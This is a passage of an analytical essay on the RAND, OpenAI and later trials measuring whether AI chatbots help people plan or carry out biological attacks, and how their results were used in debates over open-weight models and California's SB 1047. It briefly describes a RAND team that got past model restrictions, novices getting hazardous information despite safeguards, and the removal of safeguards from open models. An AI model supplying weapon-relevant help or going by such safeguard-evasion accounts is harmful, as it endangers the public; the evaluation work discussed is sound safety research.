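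5. A stricter threshold also hides real effects. Suppose GPT-4 truly raised scores by 0.8 standard deviations, which statisticians usually call a large effect. With 25 people in each group, a single test at 0.05 would detect it about 87 percent of the time, and a test at 0.001 about 34 percent of the time.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a frequent critic of AI companies, argued that OpenAI had used the wrong test. The correction for multiple comparisons is meant for what he called "fishing expeditions", in which a researcher makes many comparisons without a clear hypothesis and reports whichever one succeeds. OpenAI had an obvious hypothesis from the start, that people with the model would be more accurate. Marcus thought a single test of that hypothesis needed no correction, and that the company had underreported the risk, probably by accident.

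He is largely right about the main question. When testing whether GPT-4 made people more accurate, it makes little sense to require stronger statistical evidence just because the same study also measured how difficult people found the tasks. OpenAI partly agreed, writing that such methods guard against false positives, but that a false negative may do much more harm when the danger is a biological attack.

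But total accuracy looks like the obvious test partly because its result was significant. OpenAI could also have tested total completeness, or tested experts and students separately. The footnote gives no p-value, so readers cannot tell whether the result would have been significant under a milder correction, such as halving the threshold to account for the two cohorts. Although its correction was strict, OpenAI used one-sided tests, which check only for improvement and reach significance more easily than the two-sided tests behind RAND's p-values.

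Later guidance on correcting for multiple comparisons is mixed. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists uncorrected multiple comparisons among the threats to a sound study, while *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* warns that strict corrections can hide real risks. The latter recommends registering the analysis in advance and publishing both corrected and uncorrected p-values, which would have prevented most of this dispute.

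Marcus's other arguments are weaker. OpenAI had counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 on each task, and among experts the group with GPT-4 did better on all five. Marcus compared this to tossing five coins and getting five tails, which happens once in 32 tries. But the five results were not independent, as coin tosses are, because the same 50 people did all five tasks. A few unusually able experts in the GPT-4 group could have raised every result at once.

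He also pointed to one task on which four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the threshold, compared with one of the 25 without it, and suggested that the model might have made success four times as likely. The numbers are too small to be strong evidence for this. Even if GPT-4 made no difference, random assignment would put at least four of the five successful experts in the GPT-4 group about 17 percent of the time.

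His best point is that a study with 25 people per group that finds a gain of 0.88 points has not shown that the gain is zero, whichever significance threshold it uses. OpenAI acknowledged that its sample allowed it to detect only very large effects. The experts' scores suggest that unrestricted GPT-4 probably helped them somewhat to find and organise information, but they don't measure whether that would have helped anyone build a weapon.

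### What neither experiment measured

Walsh thought both organisations had claimed too much. RAND said in its press release that language models do not increase the risk of an attack, but its experiment tested only planning. OpenAI wrote about uplift in "biological threat creation", but tested only whether people could find information. Neither study involved laboratory work, so neither could show whether a model conveys tacit knowledge or helps someone recover from a failed experiment. Researchers studied that question in a 2025 laboratory trial with novices.

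A chatbot that improves written answers may be useless in the laboratory, in which case OpenAI's small gains overstate the danger. But a chatbot might also help most by patiently advising someone when an experiment goes wrong, which a written test would miss. OpenAI's researchers found that detailed dangerous material was easier to find online than they had expected. Since attacks remain rare, they concluded that the obstacle was more likely to be access to laboratories and expertise. This supports 1a3orn's blocker principle, that information is dangerous only if attackers are held back by not having it.

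Walsh also criticised the scoring. On OpenAI's tasks, a participant who missed an early step got no credit for later steps in that part of the answer, so someone who knew nearly everything could score about the same as someone who knew nothing. This makes the scores a poor measure of how much people learned, although the rule is defensible because a real attacker who fails at the first step also fails. RAND gave each plan a single score, so two plans with the same score could have failed for different reasons and need very different amounts of work to fix.

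The main groups in both studies also did not include the untrained people at the centre of the public warnings. Legislators had heard that AI might enable such people to cause a pandemic, but RAND's main teams included members with biology experience, and OpenAI's students, whose median age was 25, were more educated than it had intended. Two of RAND's extra teams had little knowledge of biology and did poorly despite having a model. RAND had no similar teams without a model for comparison, so the model could have helped these two a good deal even though their plans were bad.

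RAND did not test any model without safeguards, which is the largest gap for the debate over open-weight models. Its teams lost time to refusals that someone who had downloaded a model and removed its restrictions would not have faced. OpenAI's experts scored higher with an unrestricted model, whereas RAND's teams wrote slightly less viable plans on average when they had a model. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the two experiments differed in almost everything else, including the tasks, the time allowed and whether people worked in teams. Still, a critic who cited RAND's result as proof that releasing model weights was safe was relying on an experiment that had not tested a model without safeguards.

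Neither experiment could test later models. OpenAI used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, without web browsing or data analysis tools. A null result for models of that age was close to what Amodei had told the Senate to expect, but it was evidence against the claim that chatbots were already giving attackers substantial help. In 2025 RAND published *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), which reached a very different conclusion about newer models.

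### RAND's decision to publish

Only weeks after Politico reported its ties to Open Philanthropy, RAND published the result that critics would use against the biorisk warnings. This is more telling because the study involved the people whose influence had aroused suspicion. Mouton and colleagues thanked Jeff Alstott for overseeing the research programme that included the study, and Jason Matheny for stressing the importance of research on AI and biological risks.

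RAND's decision to publish would be stronger evidence of its independence if it could have quietly dropped the study. Many people had been waiting for the comparison since the interim report in October, and withholding it would have caused a scandal. But RAND had also chosen to include an internet-only group before anyone knew the result, which Gopal and colleagues had not done. Leaving that group out would have been an easy way to get alarming findings regardless of the truth, and including it meant risking an embarrassing result.

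OpenAI's incentives were different, since a finding that GPT-4 was dangerous could have hurt its business. It corrected for multiple tests, which made the risk look smaller, but disclosed in the same document that a simpler analysis would have led to the opposite conclusion. The two studies were also not fully independent, because Gryphon Scientific supplied participants and scorers to RAND and wrote and graded the tasks for OpenAI. Anything its specialists overlooked when judging biological threats could have affected both results.

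## How the null results were used against AI regulation, and the replies

Opponents of AI regulation drew three conclusions from the RAND and OpenAI experiments. Some argued that the danger was small, and others that lawmakers had nearly regulated because of a false alarm. A few accused the people behind the warnings of hiding their real aim. Most published critics did not make that accusation, and arguments about the size of a danger or the timing of a law don't depend on anyone's motives.

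### How small the danger looked

Responding to RAND's interim report in November 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that the danger was small. He granted that a chatbot might save an attacker a little time compared with a search engine, then asked whether the attacker knew how to do "the hard lab work that's required". DailyAI wrote that RAND's final report "confirmed LeCun's assessment", but the report supports only his remark about search engines, because RAND's teams wrote plans and were not tested on lab work.

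A RAND report by Mouton and colleagues also gave the sceptics historical figures to cite. It counted 36 attacks with biological weapons among the 209,706 terrorist attacks of the past 50 years in the Global Terrorism Database. That is about 0.02 percent, although the report misprints it as 0.0001 percent. The 36 attacks killed an average of 0.25 people each, or nine in total. If AI only doubled the number of such attacks, it would add nine deaths in half a century. But the people who gave the warnings feared a single attack far worse than any of these, and the average death toll of past failed attacks is a poor guide to that risk.

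### ITIF's case against early regulation

ITIF, the Washington think tank that had described an "about-face" by the experts, made the clearest argument about timing. On 30 April 2024 it argued that early proposals from the previous year, including a federal agency to oversee AI developers and a ban on open-source language models, would have "seriously stifled innovation" without addressing the main biosecurity concerns. It preferred to strengthen existing rules on biosecurity and laboratory safety, which apply whatever technology an attacker uses.

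Two of ITIF's quotations are firmer than they should be. ITIF attributes to RAND's report the conclusion that current models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by anyone other than a state. In the body of the report, Mouton and colleagues wrote that using the models they studied "does not appear to significantly increase the risks" of such an attack, and in its summary RAND said that using them "did not measurably change the risk". RAND is partly to blame, since Walsh found nearly the same wording as ITIF's in RAND's January publications.

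ITIF also quotes the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created, as finding that language models do "not significantly increase the risk of the creation of a bioweapon". The longer extract in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* begins with "At this time". ITIF left out those words, though its article was about whether regulation had come too early.

ITIF also quotes Amodei's warning that AI could greatly widen the range of people able to carry out a large attack "in the next few years", then treats tests of 2023 models as a retreat from such warnings. Amodei could have accepted all of those test results without changing his forecast. To show an about-face, ITIF needed examples of people who had changed their position. Its only specific example is RAND, whose interim report had not yet compared the plans.

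ITIF's argument is still strong against a ban on the open models of 2023. The evidence for such a ban came from experiments without a control group, and a ban would have immediately harmed people who used the models. The argument is weaker against rules that require testing, such as those Amodei proposed or those in Biden's executive order, because such rules produce the kind of evidence ITIF relied on. ITIF's references to "alarmist dust" and "knee-jerk reactions" were complaints about haste, and it did not accuse anyone of dishonesty.

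### The marginal-risk framework

A month after the experiments, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a method for judging claims about the dangers of open models. Their 25 authors included academics as well as staff of Meta, Hugging Face and other organisations with an interest in open models. They asked anyone who claims that open models increase a particular danger to do six things:

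1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse a model, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Give evidence of how much open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, from email scams to biological weapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six. Gopal and colleagues, for example, identified a threat in their Llama 2 experiment but gave no evidence of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues added that an incomplete study may still be sound, but it can't show by itself that open models make society less safe.

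The framework doesn't always favour open models. Kapoor and colleagues applied it to sexual images made without the subject's consent and found clear harm. Open image models had made it much easier for non-experts to produce such images of specific people, many could run on a phone, and users could easily remove the safeguards.

Kapoor and colleagues were more cautious about biology. In a footnote, they cited RAND and OpenAI for the finding that language models do not "significantly increase access to information" for an attack, compared with the internet. They thought it more important that information might not be a major barrier at all. The footnote is slightly imprecise about RAND's study, which graded finished plans rather than the information its teams found. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that existing research could not establish how large the danger was, not that it was small.

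They also noted that marginal risk depends on the comparison. Suppose 10 percent of people can complete a task with the internet, 11 percent with a closed model that refuses some requests, and 18 percent with an open model whose safeguards someone has removed. The open model adds eight percentage points compared with the internet and seven compared with the closed model. An experiment that tests only the closed model would find a one-point gain, or miss it, and would be little help to a government deciding whether to restrict open weights.

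Kapoor and colleagues set aside "speculative AI takeover scenarios", which was a reasonable limit for a paper about misuse. Their analysis therefore cannot settle a dispute with someone who wants to restrict open models mainly for fear of losing control of AI. It can only show how far biological risk supports that person's case.

Supporters of open models presented the paper as an argument about evidence. The Open Source Initiative's *New risk assessment framework offers clarity for open AI models*, a blog post by one of the co-authors, said there was "insufficient evidence" to characterise the marginal risk, but did not suggest that anyone had invented the risk.

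The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, took a similar approach in its July 2024 report on open weights, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. It examined whether open models might threaten public safety by helping non-experts design, make or use biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, or by helping people carry out cyberattacks. It recommended that the government monitor open models but not restrict them for now. NTIA also acknowledged that little was known about how well different safeguards worked, and that the protections available to closed models "might end up providing significant additional protection". Its recommendation therefore rested partly on a lack of knowledge, and it wanted the government to learn more.

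*The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, published in December 2024, found that popular concerns about AI and biology were "not supported by the available scientific evidence". Its authors included Kapoor, Bommasani and employees of the AI companies Cohere and Mistral. Its case on chatbots relied mainly on four studies: the MIT classroom exercise, which did not compare chatbots with the internet; RAND's experiment; OpenAI's experiment; and a test in which Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model without giving full details. Gryphon Scientific had worked on the last three, so they were less independent of one another than they appeared.

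The reviewers concluded from this evidence that access to information through "current, publicly available" models did not meaningfully increase the risk of an attack. But by then the models in the RAND and OpenAI experiments were more than a year old. The review also cites OpenAI's finding that a newer model, o1, could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI still considered the risk limited because o1 could not replace laboratory skills, but no published trial had compared people using o1 with people using only the internet.

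The reviewers had a stronger case for recommending that researchers study every stage of an attack, from the idea to the release of a finished agent. They knew of no experiment that linked better information to success at the later stages. They also warned that dismissing the possibility of AI-assisted biological harm "would be irresponsible", which conflicts with citing the review as proof of a false alarm.

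### California's SB 1047 and the hidden agenda

The argument over motives became much fiercer in 2024, when California considered SB 1047, an AI safety bill. State senator Scott Wiener wrote it, and the Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the 2023 statement on extinction, co-sponsored it. The bill mainly covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down, and the state could have sued them for violations. The harms it aimed to prevent included mass casualties from biological and other weapons. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

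Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener that the bill seemed "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" while largely ignoring harms such as discrimination and misinformation (House Science Committee, 2024). She said there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would lead to mass casualties or harmful weapons, and cited the paper by Kapoor and colleagues. She also cited NTIA's report to argue against discouraging the release of open models.

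Lofgren treated weapons of mass destruction and human extinction almost as a single subject, although an attack can kill thousands of people without threatening the species. But she rejected the idea of bad faith, telling Wiener that she was "confident of the good intentions" behind his bill.

From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill* turned Lofgren's complaint into an accusation. The newsletter quoted a later statement in which she found "little evidentiary basis for the bill", and said it would state outright what she had "implied far more carefully". It claimed the bill served the "baseless, non-empirical concerns of unscientific Doomer billionaires" who believed in human extinction and paid the salaries of the Center for AI Safety. This was an unfair reading of Lofgren, who had praised Wiener's intentions in her letter.

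The article comes close to making the pretext charge because it moves from a lack of evidence to the motives of the bill's backers. It doesn't mention RAND or OpenAI, and its connection to the two experiments is indirect, through a footnote in the paper that Lofgren had cited in August. The claims grew stronger along the way. RAND found no statistically significant difference among twelve plans, Kapoor and colleagues found the research insufficient to measure the risk, Lofgren found little evidence of harm, and the newsletter called the concerns baseless. The year before, policy papers warning of biorisk had based similarly strong claims on an MIT classroom exercise.

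From the New World accused the bill's supporters of deceptive legislative tactics. It said they had advertised the removal of a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, when amendments had only renamed it. It also accused Wiener of holding back overdue changes until August to influence the coverage. Even if both complaints were accurate, they wouldn't show what anyone believed about biological weapons. The article also describes the donors as people who believe "verbatim" in human extinction, which suggests that they had been mostly open about their views.

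Pirate Wires' *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* also explained the bill by its sponsor's beliefs. It predicted that the bill would lead to "the gradual death of frontier open-source AI" and said this "should come as no surprise", since the Center for AI Safety had all but drafted it and many effective altruists regarded open-source AI as a threat to all life. This claim about an agenda does not depend on a null result.

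Other opponents suspected a commercial motive. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, a collection of hostile statements compiled by the technology lobby group Chamber of Progress, includes one that calls the bill "a play for regulatory capture". *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* blames the incentives behind alarm about AI more generally and complains of "threat inflation", but adds that a technology is not harmless just because alarm about it is called a technopanic.

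The full argument, from null results in biology to a hidden fear of extinction, is hard to find in the criticism published in 2024. Its parts were widely available, but different people had made them for different purposes. The best-funded opponents had little need for it. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI developers, told Wiener that his goal of protecting Californians was "laudable" but argued that his bill would fail to achieve it. The firm saw "little marginal benefit" in also regulating the technology, because existing law already made it a crime to create biological weapons. That argument is weak for attackers who expect to die in the attack or never be caught, since the threat of prison may not deter them.

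Supporters of the bill also complained of dishonesty. In *Lies and deception*, Lovely objected to the firm's claim that developers would have to prove their models could not possibly be used for certain dangerous purposes. The bill had required only "reasonable assurance", which under the bill's text did not mean full certainty. Later amendments lowered the standard to reasonable care. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) gave a more neutral account of the dispute over open models, in which Wiener pointed to amendments that limited key requirements to models still under the developer's control.

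Some of the bill's supporters were open about their mixed motives. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047*, an account from the supporters' side, describes the endorsement of SAG-AFTRA, the screen actors' union. In its first letter, the union seemed willing to back almost any law against AI because it feared for its members' voices and jobs. A later open letter from the entertainment world showed more interest in existential risk. An organisation that supports a safety bill to protect jobs fits the idea of a pretext better than one that has publicly warned of extinction, but either motive could be discovered without a biology experiment.

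### Warnings about future models

The most common reply to the null results was that the warnings had been about future models. This reply is strongest for people who had said so beforehand. Seger and colleagues wrote in November 2023, two months before the results, that their paper would focus on "forthcoming models". Amodei had told the Senate that existing models were unreliable and had given dates for his forecast.

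The reply that the warnings were about future models doesn't work for everyone who gave them. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #10* presented the MIT exercise in 2023 as a demonstration about "today's" language models. It also said that advances in AI and biotechnology meant "a much larger group of people could have the power" to cause a global catastrophe. If that was a warning about chatbots already on the market, RAND's result counts against it, and it can't be defended afterwards by pointing to the next generation of models. The centre later co-sponsored SB 1047, so critics had reason to ask what it had learned from the result.

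DailyAI quotes Mouton as saying that the failure of current models to close the knowledge gap "doesn't preclude the possibility that they may be able to in the future". He said this when RAND announced the results, before critics could accuse him of making excuses. In the report, he and his colleagues also allowed that planning an attack might be so complex "as to always remain outside the frontier". Since they accepted that the danger might never arrive, they were not protecting a theory from refutation.

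People who thought regulation premature should have been able to say what result would make it timely, just as advocates should be able to say when the danger will arrive. ITIF did not name such a result. If every null result is taken to show that rules are premature, and every alarming result is taken as a reason for more study, then no experiment could count in favour of rules.

### What the other replies can support

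Many defenders of the warnings replied that a non-significant difference is not the same as no effect. This was a valid objection to critics who claimed the studies had ruled out uplift, but it did not supply the evidence of uplift that was missing in 2023. Advocates who wanted to restrict existing open models on biological grounds still needed a reason to think the models helped attackers, and a study too small to rule out such help does not provide one.

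People discussing RAND's result on AI-risk forums also stressed that the models in the study had safeguards, which an attacker could remove from an open model. Mouton and colleagues thought that models without safeguards might have been less capable at the time, but that later ones could be "both more proficient and less restricted".

In reply, someone in the discussion cited the results of an extra team that RAND had added because the others were struggling with refusals. Its members were skilled at getting past a model's restrictions, and they wrote the highest-scoring plan in the study, at 5.24 points. According to RAND, the team succeeded because it read the scientific literature carefully, and its skill at getting past restrictions played no part. The score may also be too high. Only four experts graded the plan, without the group discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more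 than half a point on average. A similar reduction would have put it below the best plan in the main experiment, which scored 5.11.

One team is too few to show that safeguards make no difference, but its experience weakens the claim that only refusals prevented the models from being useful. The objection about safeguards became more important after the study, when Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. Andreessen Horowitz listed it at the time as one of the three models that had used the most computing power. Neither experiment could show what an attacker might do with that model.

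Defenders could also say that a fair test was the right response to an uncertain danger. Mouton and colleagues wanted to replace anecdotes about disturbing chatbot answers with measurements, and they designed a study whose results could have counted against either side. In their notes, they used Andrew Ng's analogy that planning to win an Olympic medal is very different from winning one, though Ng rejects the extinction argument.

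The reaction on the forums supports this reply. One person shared the null result with fellow effective altruists partly because they had helped spread the earlier alarming claims and thought the correction deserved equal attention. Another was disappointed that it got less attention than papers with worse comparisons or none. On another forum, a member replaced a headline about what RAND believed with a narrower one, objecting that such a large organisation does not hold such specific beliefs. These were a few self-selected people, and their candour is weak evidence about lobbyists in Washington. Still, a community that used biology only as a pretext would have had little reason to publicise the result.

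A later essay, *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, provides a more direct test of the pretext charge because it declines to use the biological argument when it was available. It estimates that releasing the weights of models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons might cause 100,000 deaths a year on average, with great uncertainty. But it also says that open models reduce the larger danger of losing control of AI by enough to outweigh those deaths. It therefore concludes that people whose main concern is existential risk should not campaign against releasing models at this level of capability, though the answer might change for more dangerous ones.

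This calculation may be disturbing, and its estimate of deaths is speculative. But it shows that people who fear extinction do not automatically support restricting open models. The pretext charge depends on fears about biology and loss of control leading to the same policy, but this writer saw loss of control as a reason against restriction, even though biology was a reason for it.

### If-then commitments

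An if-then commitment requires a developer to take a particular precaution, such as stronger security or keeping the weights private, if a test shows that its model can do a particular dangerous thing. Otherwise, the developer may proceed. The responsible scaling policies that some AI companies began adopting in 2023 are collections of such commitments.

Seger and colleagues quoted an early example from Anthropic, which reserved its third safety level for models that met either of two criteria. The first was that access to the model would "substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse" compared with a "non-LLM baseline", meaning what people could do without a language model. The second was that the model showed some limited ability to act autonomously. Before RAND published any of its findings, then, Anthropic had committed to judging misuse by the kind of comparison RAND made. The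 autonomy criterion was a separate reason for caution that did not depend on any result in biology.

Advocates of AI regulation can agree in advance that a model's weights may be released if a good study finds no biological uplift. This gives critics who call biorisk a pretext a way to check whether it matters to the advocates' position.

The wording of the condition for restricting a model can decide the outcome, however. Given RAND's result, a model could be released under a rule that restricts it only if an experiment shows that it helps, but not under a rule that restricts it unless an experiment rules out a gain of half a point.

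A developer could satisfy the stricter rule by running a larger, more expensive experiment. If the models made no difference and the scores varied as much as RAND's did, the developer would need roughly 40 teams instead of 12 to have even a 50% chance of passing. Under the more lenient rule, however, a developer who wants permission to release a model benefits from running a small study, because it is unlikely to detect anything. A sound commitment therefore has to specify the size of the study as well as the threshold.

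Lofgren, a Democrat on the House Science Committee, raised a related objection to SB 1047 in her letter to Wiener. She pointed out that the bill relied on government guidance that did not yet exist, and that developers had no standard tests of whether a model could cause a critical harm. This is a better argument for delay than the claim that the danger is small, because it would hold even if the danger were large. It also applies to voluntary commitments, which are only as reliable as the tests they use. The disagreement over OpenAI's statistics had shown how easily two competent readers could reach opposite conclusions about one experiment.

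Critics of if-then commitments also argue that thresholds tend only to tighten. In the discussion of *Propaganda or Science*, one commenter noted that Anthropic already placed GPT-4-level models in its second safety category and wanted its policy to be a template for laws. The commenter would have been "only mildly surprised" by laws banning open models at that level, and thought many people were aiming for them. The United States did not pass such a law, and NTIA recommended against restrictions the following summer. But the worry was reasonable, because a company's voluntary category can become a legal one without anyone testing whether it makes sense for open models.

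Andreessen Horowitz predicted that the number of AI models covered by SB 1047 would at least triple within a year, even if legislators left the bill unchanged. The bill defined some of the models it covered by the computing power used to train them, and the computing power used to train AI models was growing about fourfold a year. From 2027, the new regulator could also have changed the definition, with no limits on its discretion. The firm compared the bill to American export controls of the 1990s, whose definition of a supercomputer would include a modern smartphone.

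Washington raised the export limits several times as ordinary computers improved, which weakens the firm's comparison by showing that thresholds can loosen, even if late. The bill's $100 million threshold would also have loosened in one respect, because as computing power gets cheaper, a model of fixed ability that costs $100 million to train today will eventually cost less and fall outside the rule. The firm's complaint applies best to limits based on computing power alone, which is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

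A limit based on measured uplift would not tighten just because developers bought more chips. More models would still cross it as they improved, so a fixed threshold and a steadily tightening one can look the same from outside. Telling them apart requires checking whether the required test result has changed or only the models have. Political incentives favour tightening, since an official who removes a safeguard will be blamed if an attack follows, while nobody notices if an official keeps a needless one. A commitment can counter this by stating what evidence would justify removing a restriction and requiring a new test after a set period.

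## Later measurements: virology tests, company trials and a laboratory trial with novices

In 2025, AI companies began to apply the precautions they had promised in their if-then commitments. A model had outscored most expert virologists on a written test, and Anthropic and OpenAI each released a model that they could not rule out might help a novice make a biological weapon. That summer, in the largest laboratory trial so far, novices who used AI completed the main tasks no more often than novices who had only the internet.

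### The warnings of 2025

SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety created the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The virologists had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could look things up, but could not ask a colleague or a chatbot.

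Each question lists four to ten statements, and a candidate must identify all the true ones to score. Experts average 22 percent and Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58 percent, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. If a question has six statements and a candidate judges each one independently, those scores correspond to getting about 78 and 91 percent of the individual statements right. All-or-nothing scoring therefore makes the models' lead look larger than the difference in knowledge. The test also involves no novices, so it doesn't show what an untrained person could do with a model's knowledge.

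Anthropic asked participants to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, and those with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those with only the internet. Such company trials were often tiny. *LLM novice uplift on dual use in silico biology tasks* mentions earlier uplift studies with eight to ten participants, and a ratio based on so few people is very uncertain. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the misuse threshold for its third safety level, and it released the model under that level's stricter safeguards. This followed the more demanding kind of commitment, which restricts a model unless the evidence shows that it falls short of the threshold.

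OpenAI made a similar decision. In June 2025 its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said he expected some successors of o3 to reach the company's "High" rating for biological risk, as Fortune (2025) reported. The rating applies to models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI first applied it to ChatGPT agent, as a precaution and without "definitive evidence" that the model met the definition. It then treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same way. These decisions show that the companies took the possibility of uplift seriously, but they are not measurements of it.

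In RAND's 2025 paper, Brent and McKelvey made a much firmer claim. They questioned three models from 2024 themselves and concluded that such models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. One was Llama 3.1 405B, the open-weight model released too late for the experiments of January 2024. They judged the models' instructions accurate and argued that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge. To show that determined amateurs can master difficult technical work, they cited a Norwegian extremist who taught himself enough chemistry to build a bomb.

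The paper's dialogues show that the models could state accurate instructions. But the users were the researchers, who did not compare the models with the internet, and nobody tried to carry out the instructions. As a test of uplift, the paper has the same gap as the MIT classroom exercise. The Norwegian case shows that one person succeeded at a different kind of task without a chatbot, but not how many others tried and failed.

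The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, did compare AI with the internet, and found that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus when they used AI, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that models first wrote accurate protocols in late 2024 and that laboratory work has since shown such protocols to be feasible. It also rates models up to 90 percent better than human experts at helping to troubleshoot experiments. A protocol that works for skilled people is stronger evidence of danger than a test score, although a novice would still have to carry it out.

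### Novices at a computer

In February 2026 a team mainly from the data company Scale AI and SecureBio published the clearest positive result so far from a controlled study. *LLM novice uplift on dual use in silico biology tasks* reports results from novices who worked on eight sets of biology problems at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who could use several AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts working without AI had scores on four of the problem sets, and the novices with AI beat them on three.

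The interval excludes a small effect, so this study avoids the imprecision of the 2024 experiments, but it has other weaknesses. Only 57 people took part. Ten of them, with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, did the written and multiple-choice problems, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and most did a single long task, either with AI or without it. Some participants had experience testing language models, which an ordinary novice would lack.

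Participants also knew whether they had AI. Most people doing the written tasks were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for good answers. The researchers point out that this gave them little reason to cheat. It also gave those without AI little reason to persist with a problem that looked hopeless, so some of the 4.16-fold difference may come from unequal effort.

The models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so on some problems a novice could have done better by copying the model's answer. The study therefore shows that AI gives untrained people access to good answers, including some that previously required an expert. Nearly 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be used for harm, despite the models' safeguards. How much such answers help an attacker depends on how much of the attacker's work consists of questions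 a model can answer in text.

That share may be growing. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, which carry out computer tasks by themselves, on three kinds of work that combine biology with programming. Every agent beat the median expert on all three. In three laboratory checks, code written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high ran a laboratory robot and produced the intended result. Using such a robot takes less manual skill, but a person still needs the robot, the supplies and enough understanding to notice when something has gone wrong.

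### The Active Site trial

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI and biology, tested 153 novices over eight weeks in a real laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Earlier laboratory studies had no more than ten participants or lasted only a short time. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Most participants were undergraduates, half of them in fields related to biology, and none had more than two weeks' experience of the main kinds of laboratory work involved.

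The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models had no safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so the trial largely avoids the objection that refusals had held back RAND's teams. All participants had four hours of training in using chatbots before learning which group they were in.

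Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had an equipped laboratory and supplies, but no teacher or written procedures. For each of five tasks, they received only a goal and could try as often as they liked. The three core tasks together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

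Hong and colleagues' main outcome was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. They had registered it in advance, which prevented a dispute like the one over which of OpenAI's tests counted.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.759 |
| Most successful core task, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
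| Same task, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 0.025 |

The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI either making success much rarer or more than doubling the success rate. One more success would have brought the AI group almost level, and two more would have put it ahead.

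The trial was too small because so few people succeeded. When planning it, the researchers had assumed that 18.8 percent would complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4 percent with it, and about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect a difference that large. Detecting a doubling from the rate they actually observed, from 6.6 to 13.2 percent, takes many more. For an 80 percent chance of a significant result in a one-sided test, the number needed in each group is approximately:

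(1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868) / 0.066² ≈ 250

The first bracket combines the significance threshold with the desired power. The second measures how much chance affects the two success rates, and the divisor is the square of the difference between them. Active Site had less than a third of the number the formula requires. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had about 36 percent power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73 percent to detect a tripling. With easier tasks, the same trial could have been conclusive, because detecting a doubling of the success rate from 20 to 40 percent takes only about 62 people per group.

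The trial does count against a very large effect. If the internet group's 6.6 percent is about right, even the top of the confidence interval implies that only 17 percent of novices with AI would have finished. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict them (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was 12 percent without AI and 27 percent with it. The 17 virologists were the least accurate, with median forecasts of 30 and 40 percent, while people with a record of accurate forecasting predicted 8 and 16 percent. These groups are small, but people who worry about AI were not the only ones who overestimated the results.

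### Signs of a smaller effect

Novices with AI did better on some measures that Hong and colleagues treated as secondary. They succeeded more often at four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was significant when the analysis included everyone. On the core task with the highest success rate, they also finished about six days sooner. The result for regular attenders looks stronger, but it was one of many comparisons and leaves out people who dropped out, and whether someone stays may depend on how well the chatbot is helping.

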